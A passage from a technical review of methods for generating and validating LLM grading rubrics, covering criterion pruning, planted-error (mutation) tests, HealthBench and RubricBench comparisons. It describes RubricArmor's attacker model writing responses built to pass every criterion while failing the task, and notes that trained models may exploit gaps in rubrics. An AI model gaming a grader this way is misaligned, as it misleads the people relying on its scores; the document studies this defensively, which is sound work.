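Eight responses are too few to measure an edge precisely. Suppose half of each model's responses would pass a criterion in the long run, so its true edge is zero. If the judge gives each response a fixed verdict, the number of passes among the five strong responses follows a binomial distribution, and so does the number among the three weak ones. Adding up the combinations with an edge below −0.10 gives

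| Weak responses that pass | Probability | Dropped if strong passes are at most | Probability of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.125 | Never dropped | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.375 | 1 of 5 | 0.188 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.375 | 2 of 5 | 0.500 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.125 | 4 of 5 | 0.969 |

Multiplying each pair of probabilities and adding the results gives 0.38, so Rubricon would drop this criterion 38% of the time even though neither model does better on it.

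A criterion that works as intended is less likely to be deleted, but it still can be. If the true pass rates are 0.7 for the stronger model and 0.5 for the weaker one, the same calculation gives an 18% chance of deletion. If the rates are reversed, so that the criterion favours the weaker model, it still has a 41% chance of being kept.

The cut-off of −0.10 offers little protection against this noise. If each response's verdict is fixed, a criterion's edge (the pass rate of the five strong responses minus that of the three weak ones) is always a multiple of one fifteenth. The only negative edge for which a criterion is not deleted is −0.07, which occurs when three strong responses and two weak ones pass.

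Judging each response three times reduces the judge's random errors, but not the random variation in which responses the models wrote. Sampling twenty responses from each model would lower the chance of deletion from 38% to about 21% for the criterion with no edge, and from 18% to about 2% for the criterion with pass rates of 0.7 and 0.5.

The risk is lower for most criteria than for these examples, because nearly all responses from at least one of the models pass, or nearly all fail. In Rubricon's first round, pruning removed about 14% of criteria, including those judged shallow. Noise matters most for criteria with intermediate pass rates, which often distinguish between responses from the same model.

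Judging errors can also create a false edge. In one example from Tkachenko and colleagues, a user asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available in a Nigerian village. One criterion applies only if the response mentions lidocaine's status as an essential medicine. GPT-5.2's response doesn't mention it, so the criterion didn't apply, but the judge failed the response anyway. Rubricon later removed the criterion as shallow, although the mistake was in the judging. Errors like this can give a sound criterion a negative edge if they affect the stronger model's responses more often.

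### When the stronger model's answer isn't better

Even a precisely measured difference in pass rates shows only which model passes a criterion more often. The stronger model may share the weaker one's mistake or make a mistake of its own, as in the second savings case. More samples would then make the developer more confident in the wrong decision.

Stronger and weaker models can also differ in style. If GPT-5.1 uses headings more often than Llama does, a criterion that rewards headings will have a positive edge whether or not headings make the answer better. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested how style affects rubric scores by pairing concise, better responses with worse ones that had been made longer or given added formatting. Judges using rubrics generally became less accurate, especially on chat and safety questions. Comparing additional responses while writing the rubric reduced the problem.

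Developers could reduce the effect of style by having a model rewrite the better and worse responses to a similar length and format before judging them. If a criterion favored the better responses before the rewriting but not after, it was probably measuring style. However, the rewriting might introduce errors, and it would be unsuitable for tasks where format matters.

In an appendix, Shen and colleagues warn that the filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, calibrated uncertainty or a refusal, and they recommend turning it off in such areas. A developer could instead compare responses from several strong models or exempt the kinds of criteria known to cause problems. Shen and colleagues don't define quality as whatever the stronger model does. They call the filter a conservative sanity check and say the rest of RRD doesn't depend on it.

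That position is sensible, but the evidence cited for the filter is indirect. The cited research shows that strong models agree well with people when judging responses. A model that judges answers well doesn't necessarily write better ones on every criterion. For example, it may give a higher score to an answer that asks for the interest rate, yet assume a rate in its own answer.

In one of Tkachenko and colleagues' examples, a user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts and now has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. One criterion required the response not to state with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it by calling the condition anaphylaxis, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed by writing that it "could be anaphylaxis". Rubricon removed the criterion as misaligned. That was probably right, because Claude's response scored higher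 on the physicians' rubric for this question, which didn't score certainty. But the same criterion might matter for a mild rash. If the stronger model tends to sound more confident in both situations, the edge will be negative in both.

Tkachenko and colleagues accept that the stronger model's response won't always be better, so they choose models far apart in ability to make exceptions unlikely. This makes it more certain which response is better, but it also makes the test less relevant to the small differences that a rubric may later have to detect. A criterion that easily separates GPT-5.1's responses from Llama 3.1 8B's can still be useless for choosing between two responses from GPT-5.1.

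A criterion can also have an edge of zero between the models and still correctly separate the better responses from the worse ones within each model. This happens if each model asks for the missing interest rate half the time. Separating responses within a model matters in reinforcement learning, where the rewards compare responses from a single model. Both responses in each JudgeBench pair also come from a single model, GPT-4o, so RRD's gains there suggest that its rubrics can make such distinctions, but they don't show that the strong-against-weak filter helped.

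Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They argue that a developer who wants to track changes in one model's responses would more naturally alter those responses and see how the scores change than test whether a rubric distinguishes a strong model from a weak one.

### Criteria that every response passes or fails

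A criterion's edge is zero if all the sample responses pass it or all of them fail it. The test then provides no evidence about whether the criterion is right or wrong.

Rubricon's cut-off keeps these criteria, because an edge of zero is above −0.10, but they lower a draft's average edge and so make it less likely to be selected. RRD splits a criterion that too many responses pass. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) describes a system for research reports that instructs its judge to exclude criteria that apply equally to all the responses.

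Removing a criterion that every response passes makes sense for ranking those responses, since the criterion can't change their order. The risk is that later responses may fail it. In the peanut example, Rubricon removed three criteria that a model had marked as shallow. They penalized responses for presenting over-the-counter medicine as adequate treatment, for saying that the situation was safe to manage at home, and for giving advice that could increase the danger.

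Tkachenko and colleagues reply that every sample response satisfied several of the removed criteria, that future responses are unlikely to have the flaws those criteria check for, and that no rubric can cover every possible failure. The final rubric still requires the response to say that over-the-counter medicine isn't enough and to tell the user to call emergency services. Its correlation with the physicians' rubric rose from 0.420 before pruning to 0.925 after, but with only eight responses, a few changes in rank can change the correlation a lot.

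Their reply is stronger for grading than for training. A model trained on a reward may start producing responses unlike the samples, and the pruned rubric has no general criterion against dangerous advice. If such advice helped a response earn points on other criteria, nothing in the rubric would directly penalize it. Keeping a safety criterion that every sample passes requires one more judgment per response. Developers could keep such criteria on a separate list, exempt from the edge test, and check them on deliberately damaged responses.

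Criteria that every response fails can be equally important. If all eight responses to the savings question assumed an interest rate, the criterion "asks the user for the interest rate" would have an edge of zero. Rubricon's cut-off would keep it, but a developer who required a positive edge would delete it. The criterion can't rank the current responses, but it would reward the first response that asks for the rate.

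### Expert answers against degraded ones

A developer can avoid relying on a stronger model by using answers from human experts. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) used physician-written answers from HealthBench as the good responses. To make bad ones, they gave the model Qwen3-30B a health question with rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to follow those rubrics. For example, a question about a child's fever might get an answer written to meet criteria for a question about back pain. They then counted how often a rubric gave the physician's answer the higher score.

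The first test used human-written criteria. Judges chose the physician's answer most often when the criteria were specific to the question. They chose it less often with 37 criteria shared across many questions or with five general ones covering qualities such as accuracy and completeness, partly because good and bad answers often met the same broad criteria and tied.

Dhole and Agichtein then tested model-written rubrics. These did better when the model was first given expert rubrics for similar questions than when it was given none or randomly chosen ones. The test is useful for comparing ways of generating rubrics, but it scores each rubric as a whole, so it doesn't identify which criteria to remove.

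The test also depends on the physicians' answers being better than the degraded ones. Skalnes and colleagues checked this by applying HealthBench's expert rubrics to pairs made in the same way, and the rubrics scored the physician's answer higher only about 60% of the time. Their sample included 92 questions with a physician's answer, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. They counted ties as failures, so the degraded answer didn't necessarily score higher in the other 40%.

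Even so, 60% is low for rubrics that are supposed to represent expert judgment, possibly because the physicians' answers fail many of the criteria. Dhole and Agichtein note that these answers aren't necessarily perfect under HealthBench's own rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the answers scored poorly, and used them only as examples, not as model answers. A physician may give sound but brief advice that leaves out points the rubric rewards, while a language model may mention many of those points even when told to follow the wrong rubric.

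The degraded answers may also be too good to serve as the worse responses. When Skalnes and colleagues gave eight models an unrelated rubric, the models' answers failed between 9% and 37% of the expert criteria that their ordinary answers had passed. GPT-5's answers failed 13%, and its average score fell only from 0.67 to 0.58. Capable models apparently still answered the question while following the unrelated rubric.

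The 60% result doesn't show whether the expert rubrics or the quality labels are at fault. A generated rubric that gave the physician's answer the higher score in every pair would disagree with the expert rubric on many pairs, and could be better or worse than it. The test can still reveal differences between the models that write rubrics. Rubrics from Claude Opus 5 gave the physician's answer the higher score 13 percentage points more often than those from the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 23 points. But before using such pairs to delete criteria, a developer should have experts read a sample and confirm that the answers labeled better are in fact better.

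## Testing criteria on responses with planted errors

Two responses from different models usually differ in many ways at once, so a gap in their scores doesn't show which difference caused it. A developer can avoid this problem by adding a single known error to a copy of a good response and scoring both versions. If the scores are the same, either no criterion covers the error or the judge failed to apply one that does.

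Programmers have long used this method, called mutation testing, to check their tests. They break a program in a small way, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus, and run the tests again. If every test still passes, the programmer knows the tests have a gap there. A developer can check a rubric the same way, by planting an error in a response and seeing whether the criteria catch it. Aich and colleagues instead damaged the rubrics, to test inspection methods.

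The method is particularly useful for finding missing criteria, which reading and voting tend not to reveal. If a planted error doesn't lower a response's score, the rubric may lack a criterion that covers it.

### Building and using a catalogue of errors

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MUBRIC*, turned this idea into a system for writing rubrics. To build a catalogue of errors, they first sampled 1,000 tasks from OpenRubrics, each with a better and a worse response. A model read each pair with its label and listed the defects in the worse response. It then grouped the defects by how someone could introduce them into a good response (for example, by leaving something out or making up a fact) and by the quality they damage, such as completeness.

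This produced 201 "mutation operators". Each has a condition for when it applies and an instruction for creating the error. For example, one applies to responses with explicit reasoning, and a model following its instruction makes one step invalid while keeping the final answer.

For a new task, Mubric follows these steps:

1. The judge model writes a first rubric from the task alone, and another model writes a reference response.
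2. A selector model picks the operators that fit the response and decides where to apply them. Each error goes into its own copy.
3. A verifier model keeps a copy only if the error is present and makes the response worse.
4. The judge scores the original and the copies from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and Mubric combines the results into a weighted total out of 100.
5. The penalty is large enough if the total falls by at least 8 points or the score on any criterion falls by at least 2. If neither happens, the judge repeats the scoring three times and the majority result decides.
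6. A refiner model receives the errors that cost too little. It can clarify a criterion, change a weight or add a criterion, and it has to state a general requirement instead of describing the particular error.
7. The judge rescores the same copies, and Mubric keeps the revision only if it penalises the errors more.

The threshold for single criteria matters in long rubrics because each criterion has little effect on the total. With 14 equally weighted criteria, losing two of the four marks on one of them lowers the total by only 3.6 points. But Mubric accepts a two-mark drop on any criterion, even one unrelated to the error, and repeats the scoring only when the penalty seems too small. A random judging mistake can therefore let a rubric pass even if it has no criterion that covers the planted error.

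### A false claim in a tahini recipe

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to make tahini. The reference response says to toast the sesame seeds lightly because burnt seeds taste bitter. Mubric replaced this explanation with the false claim that toasting removes all of the seeds' natural oils.

The first rubric had seven criteria, including one for using sesame seeds and one for giving clear preparation steps. The copy with the false claim scored 100, the same as the original. The refiner then added an eighth criterion, with a weight of 2, against false claims about ingredients and methods. It also revised two existing criteria in response to other planted errors.

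| | Original | Copy with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Total under the first rubric | 100 | 100 |
| New criterion: no false claims | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Revised criterion: ingredient quantities | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total under the revised rubric | 100 | 87.5 |

The copy loses three quarters of the new criterion's weight, or 1.5. If the quantities criterion also has a weight of 2, the copy loses another 0.5 there. The combined loss would then be 2 out of a total weight of 16, which matches the 12.5 points in the table.

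The mark lost for quantities is probably a judging mistake, since the false claim didn't change any quantity. The mistake would have been much harder to notice if the two recipes had been written separately.

A planted error can also expose a problem with the judge instead of the rubric. In another example, a response estimates how many words people speak each day, and Mubric changed the result of 130 × 60 from 7,800 to 78,000. The first rubric already required consistent arithmetic with no major errors, but the judge gave full marks, including in all three repeats. Once the criterion explicitly mentioned intermediate calculations, the judge gave 0 out of 4. A more careful judge might have caught the error under the original wording.

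### How much the planted errors helped

Yang and colleagues tested Mubric on 703 pairs of ordinary responses from RubricBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench. Across two judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, its rubrics gave the preferred response the higher score 57.3% of the time. The rate was 49.8% for the best of six alternatives, Fu and colleagues' method of having one model play several roles. Some methods did far worse than guessing, probably because ties counted as failures.

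They also removed parts of the system, using only the Gemini judge:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First rubric, without revision | 47.9% |
| Revised by the same refiner without planted errors | 45.4% |
| Revised using errors invented for each task | 44.2% |
| Revised using errors from the catalogue | 51.8% |

Revising the rubrics without planted errors made them slightly worse, which fits the earlier finding that models gain little from rereading their own rubrics. Errors invented on the spot didn't help either, so it seems important that the catalogued errors came from real responses.

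Mubric scored 3.8 percentage points higher than the first rubric, a net improvement of 27 pairs. With this judge, the first rubric already did better than the multi-role method, which scored about 45.4%. Around two fifths of Mubric's lead over that method therefore did not come from planted errors.

### Searching for responses that get through

Mubric can plant only the kinds of error in its catalogue. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Mubric's) instead uses a model to search for weaknesses in each rubric. This attacker model reads the rubric, writes a complete response that should pass every criterion while failing the task, and explains what is wrong with the response.

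An attack succeeds only if the judge passes the response on every criterion and a separate quality judge finds the defect real and serious. The quality judge doesn't see the rubric or the scores, so it can't treat meeting the criteria as evidence of quality. The attacking response doesn't have to be an altered copy of a good one, so RubricArmor, like Rubricon's probes, searches more widely but lacks a matched comparison.

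The attacks exploit criteria that are missing or too vague. The repair adds the missing criteria and makes the vague ones more precise. A revised rubric is accepted only if it gives the attacking response a lower score and a reviewer model confirms that it keeps the sound criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

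On nine sets of preference pairs, RubricArmor's average accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for the unrevised rubrics and 74.0% for the best alternative. Ties earned half credit, so these figures aren't comparable with Mubric's. On JudgeBench, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, which suggests that most repairs changed existing criteria.

Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate flaws. Both versions also skipped the quality judge's check, so the experiment doesn't show how much that check contributed.

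The benefit depended on which model wrote and repaired the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. RubricArmor's criteria are meant to state the facts a judge needs, so the extra rounds may have given the weaker model more chances to work out the right answer and put it in the rubric.

Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three small models. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures, beating the next-best method by at most 1.6 points.

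### One clinical error at a time

In medicine, a single wrong fact can matter more than everything else in a response. In *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrieves guidance from sources such as the World Health Organization, breaks it into separate facts and writes criteria from them. To test the rubrics, they had a language model change one critical clinical fact in a reference answer. A judge then compared the original with the altered copy.

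| Rubric | Original wins | Tie | Altered copy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Same general criteria for every question | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% |
| Written by GPT-4o from the question | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Written from retrieved evidence | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |

The retrieved evidence helped, but most errors still did not change the verdict. The judge also saw both answers together, which probably made the changed fact easier to spot than when scoring one response alone.

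Chen and colleagues report that the original's average score was above the copy's 97.7% of the time, much higher than its win rate. The judge could call a tie when the totals were close, so a tiny difference counts towards the 97.7% but not as a win. GPT-4o's rubrics reached 97.5%, so the two methods are almost equal on this measure.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, note that the model in this test was told to write errors that contradicted the target rubric. In their own study, the model planting the errors didn't see the rubric. It chose from 13 types, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a drug that is unsafe for the patient.

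Even physician-written rubrics missed many of these errors. On HealthBench, the original response and the version with a planted error tied most often, and the original won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Clinical reviewers agreed unanimously that the wrong doses and thresholds they checked could change a patient's care, yet the rubrics did particularly poorly at catching these errors. A rubric writer can anticipate that a response should send someone with chest pain to hospital, but not every number a response might include.

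Farrow and colleagues also tested generated rubrics on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Rubric | Judge: Qwen3-14B | Judge: Llama 3 70B | Judge: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 12 general criteria, written by hand | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
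| OpenRubrics, fairly general criteria | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub, detailed criteria | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

General criteria worked much better with GPT-4.1 than with the weaker judges, presumably because it had more medical knowledge. The detailed criteria depended less on the judge because they included the relevant facts, though RubricHub's author models had the advantage of access to the research summaries behind the questions. The criterion that Mubric added for the tahini recipe is general, so it works only if the judge can supply the fact that toasting doesn't remove the oil.

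### Errors that nobody plants

A rubric can pass this kind of test and still miss errors that nobody thought to plant. Mubric reduces this risk by taking its errors from real responses. Farrow and colleagues took theirs from published studies of medical AI and revised the list with clinicians. RubricArmor has no fixed list of errors, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker missed a problem.

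Using one model for several jobs creates another risk. In Mubric, GPT-5.4 plants the errors, verifies them and revises the rubric. In RubricArmor, the same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If the model mistakes a true statement for a false one, it can "confirm" an error that doesn't exist and add a criterion that penalises correct responses. Hiding the rubric from the quality judge doesn't prevent this, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

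Farrow and colleagues had twelve clinicians and medical students check 117 planted errors, with two reviewers per error. In about 80% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. If 20% of the errors were harmless, a rubric that missed 60% of all errors, including every harmless one, would have missed only half of the harmful ones.

Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Mubric changed 7,800 words to 78,000, it left the final estimate at 47 trillion, so the response contradicted itself. Someone who made that mistake naturally would probably have carried it through to the estimate. Farrow and colleagues accept that their planted errors are less representative than natural ones. The tests of Mubric and RubricArmor on ordinary pairs of responses are therefore better evidence of their value than the number of planted errors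 they catch.

A rubric can also fit the catalogue too closely. Mubric retests a revision on the same copies that prompted it, so passing is little evidence that the rubric catches other errors. Farrow and colleagues added their own error types to the rubrics as criteria. The judge then caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, but it frequently flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended. A developer could keep some error types out of revision and use them only for the final test, along with good responses that the rubric should not penalise.

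The tests that alter a response also depend on the original being good. If the reference response to the savings question invents a 3% interest rate, a planted arithmetic error will still lower its score under the criterion "calculates the savings accurately". The rubric will seem to work even though it rewards the invented rate. Mubric has no step for checking the reference response, so an expert should read it before anyone plants errors in it.

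## Comparing generated rubrics with expert-written ones

If experts have already written rubrics for some tasks, a developer can have the author model write rubrics for the same tasks and compare the two. Researchers match the criteria in the two rubrics by meaning, correlate the scores that the same responses get under each rubric, or have the same judge use each rubric and count how often it picks the response people preferred. Matching and correlation use the expert rubric as the standard, while the preference test uses people's choices.

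### Matching criteria by meaning

Recall is the share of expert criteria that at least one generated criterion matches. Precision is the share of generated criteria that match at least one expert criterion, and the remainder is the unmatched share. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Dhole and Agichtein give an example from HealthBench. A user in labour at a small rural health post, with no surgery unit, asks what to do if there are complications. Physicians wrote 14 criteria for the answer, and the small open model Qwen3-14B wrote 10. Four of the physicians' criteria, shortened, are:

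- A: Advises working with the post's staff to arrange immediate transport to an emergency facility
- B: Mentions serious warning signs, such as heavy bleeding
- C: Explains what to do if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby
- D: Explains what to do about heavy bleeding after the birth

The table compares five of the generated criteria with these four. A loose match means both criteria concern the same thing. A strict match means any response that passes the generated criterion must also pass the expert one.

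| Generated criterion | Loose match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends immediate transfer to a better-equipped facility | A | None |
| Gives clear steps for contacting emergency services or arranging transport | A | None |
| Lists specific danger signs, such as heavy bleeding | B | B |
| Acknowledges uncertainty where appropriate | None | None |
| Avoids a definitive diagnosis without an examination | None | None |

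With loose matching, recall is 2/4, precision is 3/5 and F1 is 0.55. Strict matching lowers these to 1/4, 1/5 and 0.22, because a response can recommend a transfer without mentioning the staff.

Skalnes and colleagues found an even larger effect on 105 HealthBench questions. When they had a model match criteria under different definitions of a match, F1 ranged from about 0.5 down to 0.1, and was lowest when one criterion had to logically imply the other. Under a single definition, the average F1 scores of the three author models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, differed by at most 0.04. A developer can therefore use F1 to compare author models, but a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how a match was defined.

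When similarity is rated on a scale, the measured precision still depends on which rating counts as a match. Dhole and Agichtein have a model rate each pair of criteria from 0 (unrelated) to 9 (same meaning), and take the highest rating for each criterion. Skalnes and colleagues applied this method to those of Opus 5's criteria that a sample response already passed. Of these, 93% had a highest rating of at least 1, 41% had at least 5, and 3% had 9. Each percentage is the precision a developer would report using that rating as the cutoff for a match.

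Logical implication is probably too strict a test for most purposes. Two criteria can produce the same score on every response that models write even if neither implies the other. In the labour example, nearly every response that recommends a transfer might also mention the staff. Checking this requires scoring some responses with both criteria.

### Correlating the scores

The correlations from Tkachenko and colleagues, described earlier, compare how two rubrics rank several models' responses to the same task. Dhole and Agichtein instead take one physician's answer per question and correlate the two rubrics' scores across questions. This correlation can be high just because some answers are more thorough than others, and it doesn't show that the generated rubric can rank two answers to the same question.

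Skalnes and colleagues also found that the size of either correlation changed with the set of models that wrote the responses, though the ranking of the three models that wrote the rubrics stayed fairly stable.

Dhole and Agichtein measured both similarity and score correlation for several ways of generating rubrics with Qwen3-14B on 300 HealthBench questions. In the table below, ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, and the similarity column is an F1 computed from the 0-to-9 ratings after rescaling them to 0–1.

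| How the model wrote rubrics | ROUGE-1 | Similarity in meaning | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| With randomly chosen expert rubrics as examples | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| After fine-tuning on expert rubrics | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| With expert rubrics for similar questions as examples | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

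Reinforcement learning increased similarity to the expert rubrics, which had the largest weight in its reward, but the correlation of scores fell to the lowest in the table. After fine-tuning, the model's criteria used more of the physicians' words but were less similar in meaning.

Dhole and Agichtein correctly conclude that similar wording doesn't guarantee a useful rubric, but similarity isn't irrelevant, since the method with the most similar rubrics also had the highest correlation of scores. Across the six methods they tested (the table omits a variant of the last one), the correlation of scores has a rank correlation of about 0.3 with ROUGE-1 and 0.6 with similarity in meaning. Six methods are too few to draw firm conclusions from either number, and with at most 300 questions, the smaller differences in the last column could be due to chance.

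Matching criteria by meaning would miss a fault in the labour example. Qwen gave −5 points to the criterion "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". A judge adds the points for every criterion that a response meets, so a response would lose five points for avoiding this mistake. Five of the ten criteria have their signs reversed like this. Their weights add up to −17 and the others to 17, so a response that met all ten would score zero.

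The matching model receives only the text of each criterion, not its points, so it can match two criteria whose points have opposite signs. Reversed signs may be why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 on the rubrics written from the question alone but 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, found a similar gap between resemblance and usefulness in rubrics for paper reproduction, where an AI agent tries to recreate a research paper's experiments and a rubric scores its code. They tested four ways of generating rubrics with two models. Augmenting the basic method brought the scores much closer to those from the expert rubrics, and the best version approached the human baseline, but the criteria themselves became only modestly more similar to the experts'.

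The generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, which may explain part of this result. If an expert writes one criterion for a training procedure and a model writes six for its separate steps, none of the six may closely match the expert's, even though together they test the same thing. Hong and colleagues also found that the generated rubrics tended to produce high scores and were less tailored to each paper's field. A correlation doesn't reveal uniformly high scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. A developer who plans to use a pass mark should also compare average scores.

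According to Skalnes and colleagues' summary of the study, each paper's correlation is based on only about five code repositories. Two unrelated rankings of five items have a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time, so the average over many papers is much better evidence than any single paper's result.

### How RubricBench was built

Swapping rubrics while keeping the same judge is a more direct test of their usefulness. Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench for this purpose, with 1,147 pairs of responses and a human preference for each. They took the pairs from the existing collections HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE, the last of which was labelled by users of a public chatbot site. The benchmark is 36.5% general chat, 23.9% coding, 23.8% science and mathematics, 8.8% instruction following and 7.0% safety.

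Zhang and colleagues wanted hard cases, so they kept a pair only if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The task combined several requirements, some of them possibly unstated. For example, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents implies avoiding jargon.
- The response people rejected looked better on the surface because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
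- Judge models made two or more distinct reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics. They were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, with experience evaluating language models. Two annotators worked independently on each task and saw only the instruction, so they couldn't fit their criteria to the responses. They wrote between two and ten yes/no questions, usually four to six. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping what both annotators agreed on and removing anything subjective or inessential.

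Finally, the team checked the rubrics for contradictions, overlaps and criteria with no basis in the instruction. It also tested some of the safety and reasoning rubrics on model responses to make sure they separated good responses from bad ones.

### The gap in accuracy

The table shows how often each judge chose the response people preferred. In the middle column, the judge writes its own rubric from the instruction and then applies it.

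| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |

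The judges were evidently much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. Each did 22 to 28 percentage points better with human-written rubrics than with its own, and all except DeepSeek gained less than seven points from using their own rubrics instead of none.

The size of the gap varied by kind of task. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Kind of task | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
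|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2% | 84.4% |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% |
| General chat | 54.4% | 82.1% |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% |

In one safety case, a user asked for a lurid description of a real celebrity's body. The human-written rubric required a refusal, but the generated one included criteria for detailed description and for following every instruction, so it rewarded the response that complied. Safety tasks are only 7% of the benchmark, though, and the overall gap would still be about 24 points without them.

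Generated rubrics for other tasks also took the request at face value. One user asked for Java code that would convert SQL queries to MongoDB and "handle all the cases", though handling every case isn't realistic. The human rubric required a response to admit this and say which cases it covered. The generated rubric was written as if full coverage were possible, and it required a particular library. So it favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle everything, just as the generated savings rubric favoured the invented interest rate.

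A better judge wouldn't have solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues had two people evaluate 100 of the pairs using both kinds of rubric and compared them with Gemini:

| Who applied the rubric | Human rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing Gemini with people added 7 to 9 points, while replacing its rubric added 29 to 31. With 100 pairs, the first gain is small enough that it could partly be chance, but the second is too large for that.

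Some of the remaining errors occurred when judges interpreted a human-written criterion correctly but did not apply it. For example, one rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that a response lacked it but still chose that response because its explanation was better.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes another test in which the rubric mattered far more than the judge. The task was to write reports on weaknesses that the researchers had planted in simulated environments. The share of correct reports that passed ranged from about 4% to 96% depending on what the checks required, while changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. After seeing 36 labelled reports, the model that wrote the checks revised them to make advice on fixing the weaknesses optional. Its first draft had apparently required this advice, although a correct report didn't need it.

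### More sampling does not close the gap

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more attempts would improve accuracy by increasing the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32. Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Repeated revision, described earlier, did no better.

Adding human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with eight. Two human criteria helped far more than a complete generated rubric, which had about 15 criteria with the same prompting method. More samples can help only if some contain the requirement that the others miss, and on the SQL question every sample might assume that the task is possible.

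### What the hard pairs do to the result

RubricBench's selection rules probably make the gap between generated and expert-written rubrics larger than it would be on ordinary responses. The rules favoured pairs that had misleading surface features or had already confused judge models. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek chose the preferred response only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing and means the pairs systematically misled them. In Shen and colleagues' test on PPE, where pairs had not been selected this way, GPT-4o was right about two thirds of the time without a rubric.

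The rules select cases that are hard for models but not necessarily for people. This lowers the accuracy of the models' own judgments, and probably of their rubrics too if a model misses the same things when judging and when writing criteria. The human annotators wrote their criteria separately, so the selection didn't put them at the same disadvantage. On pairs where a judge is already right two thirds of the time, even a perfect rubric could raise accuracy by only 33 percentage points, and a real one would raise it by less.

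The 22 to 28 points are therefore best read as how much generated rubrics miss in difficult cases. These cases still matter because training can push a model towards responses that only look good.

### Reruns with newer models

The newest model in Zhang and colleagues' table dates from early 2026. In November 2026, Deng, Huang and Zhao repeated the comparison with later models on 230 RubricBench tasks (*From Cases to Criteria*). Three generations of Qwen models wrote rubrics from the instruction alone, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash was the judge throughout.

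| Rubric | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 36.1% | 34.4% | 34.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.7-flash | 41.2% | 40.0% | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 28.7% | 53.3% | 35.8% | 54.9% |
| Human | – | – | – | 75.1% |

The gap to the human rubrics narrowed from about 30 points to 20 over three generations. With 230 tasks, each accuracy has a standard error of about three points, so the remaining gap is much larger than chance would explain. The human rubrics scored lower here than in the original study, perhaps because of the different judge or its treatment of ties, so comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between them.

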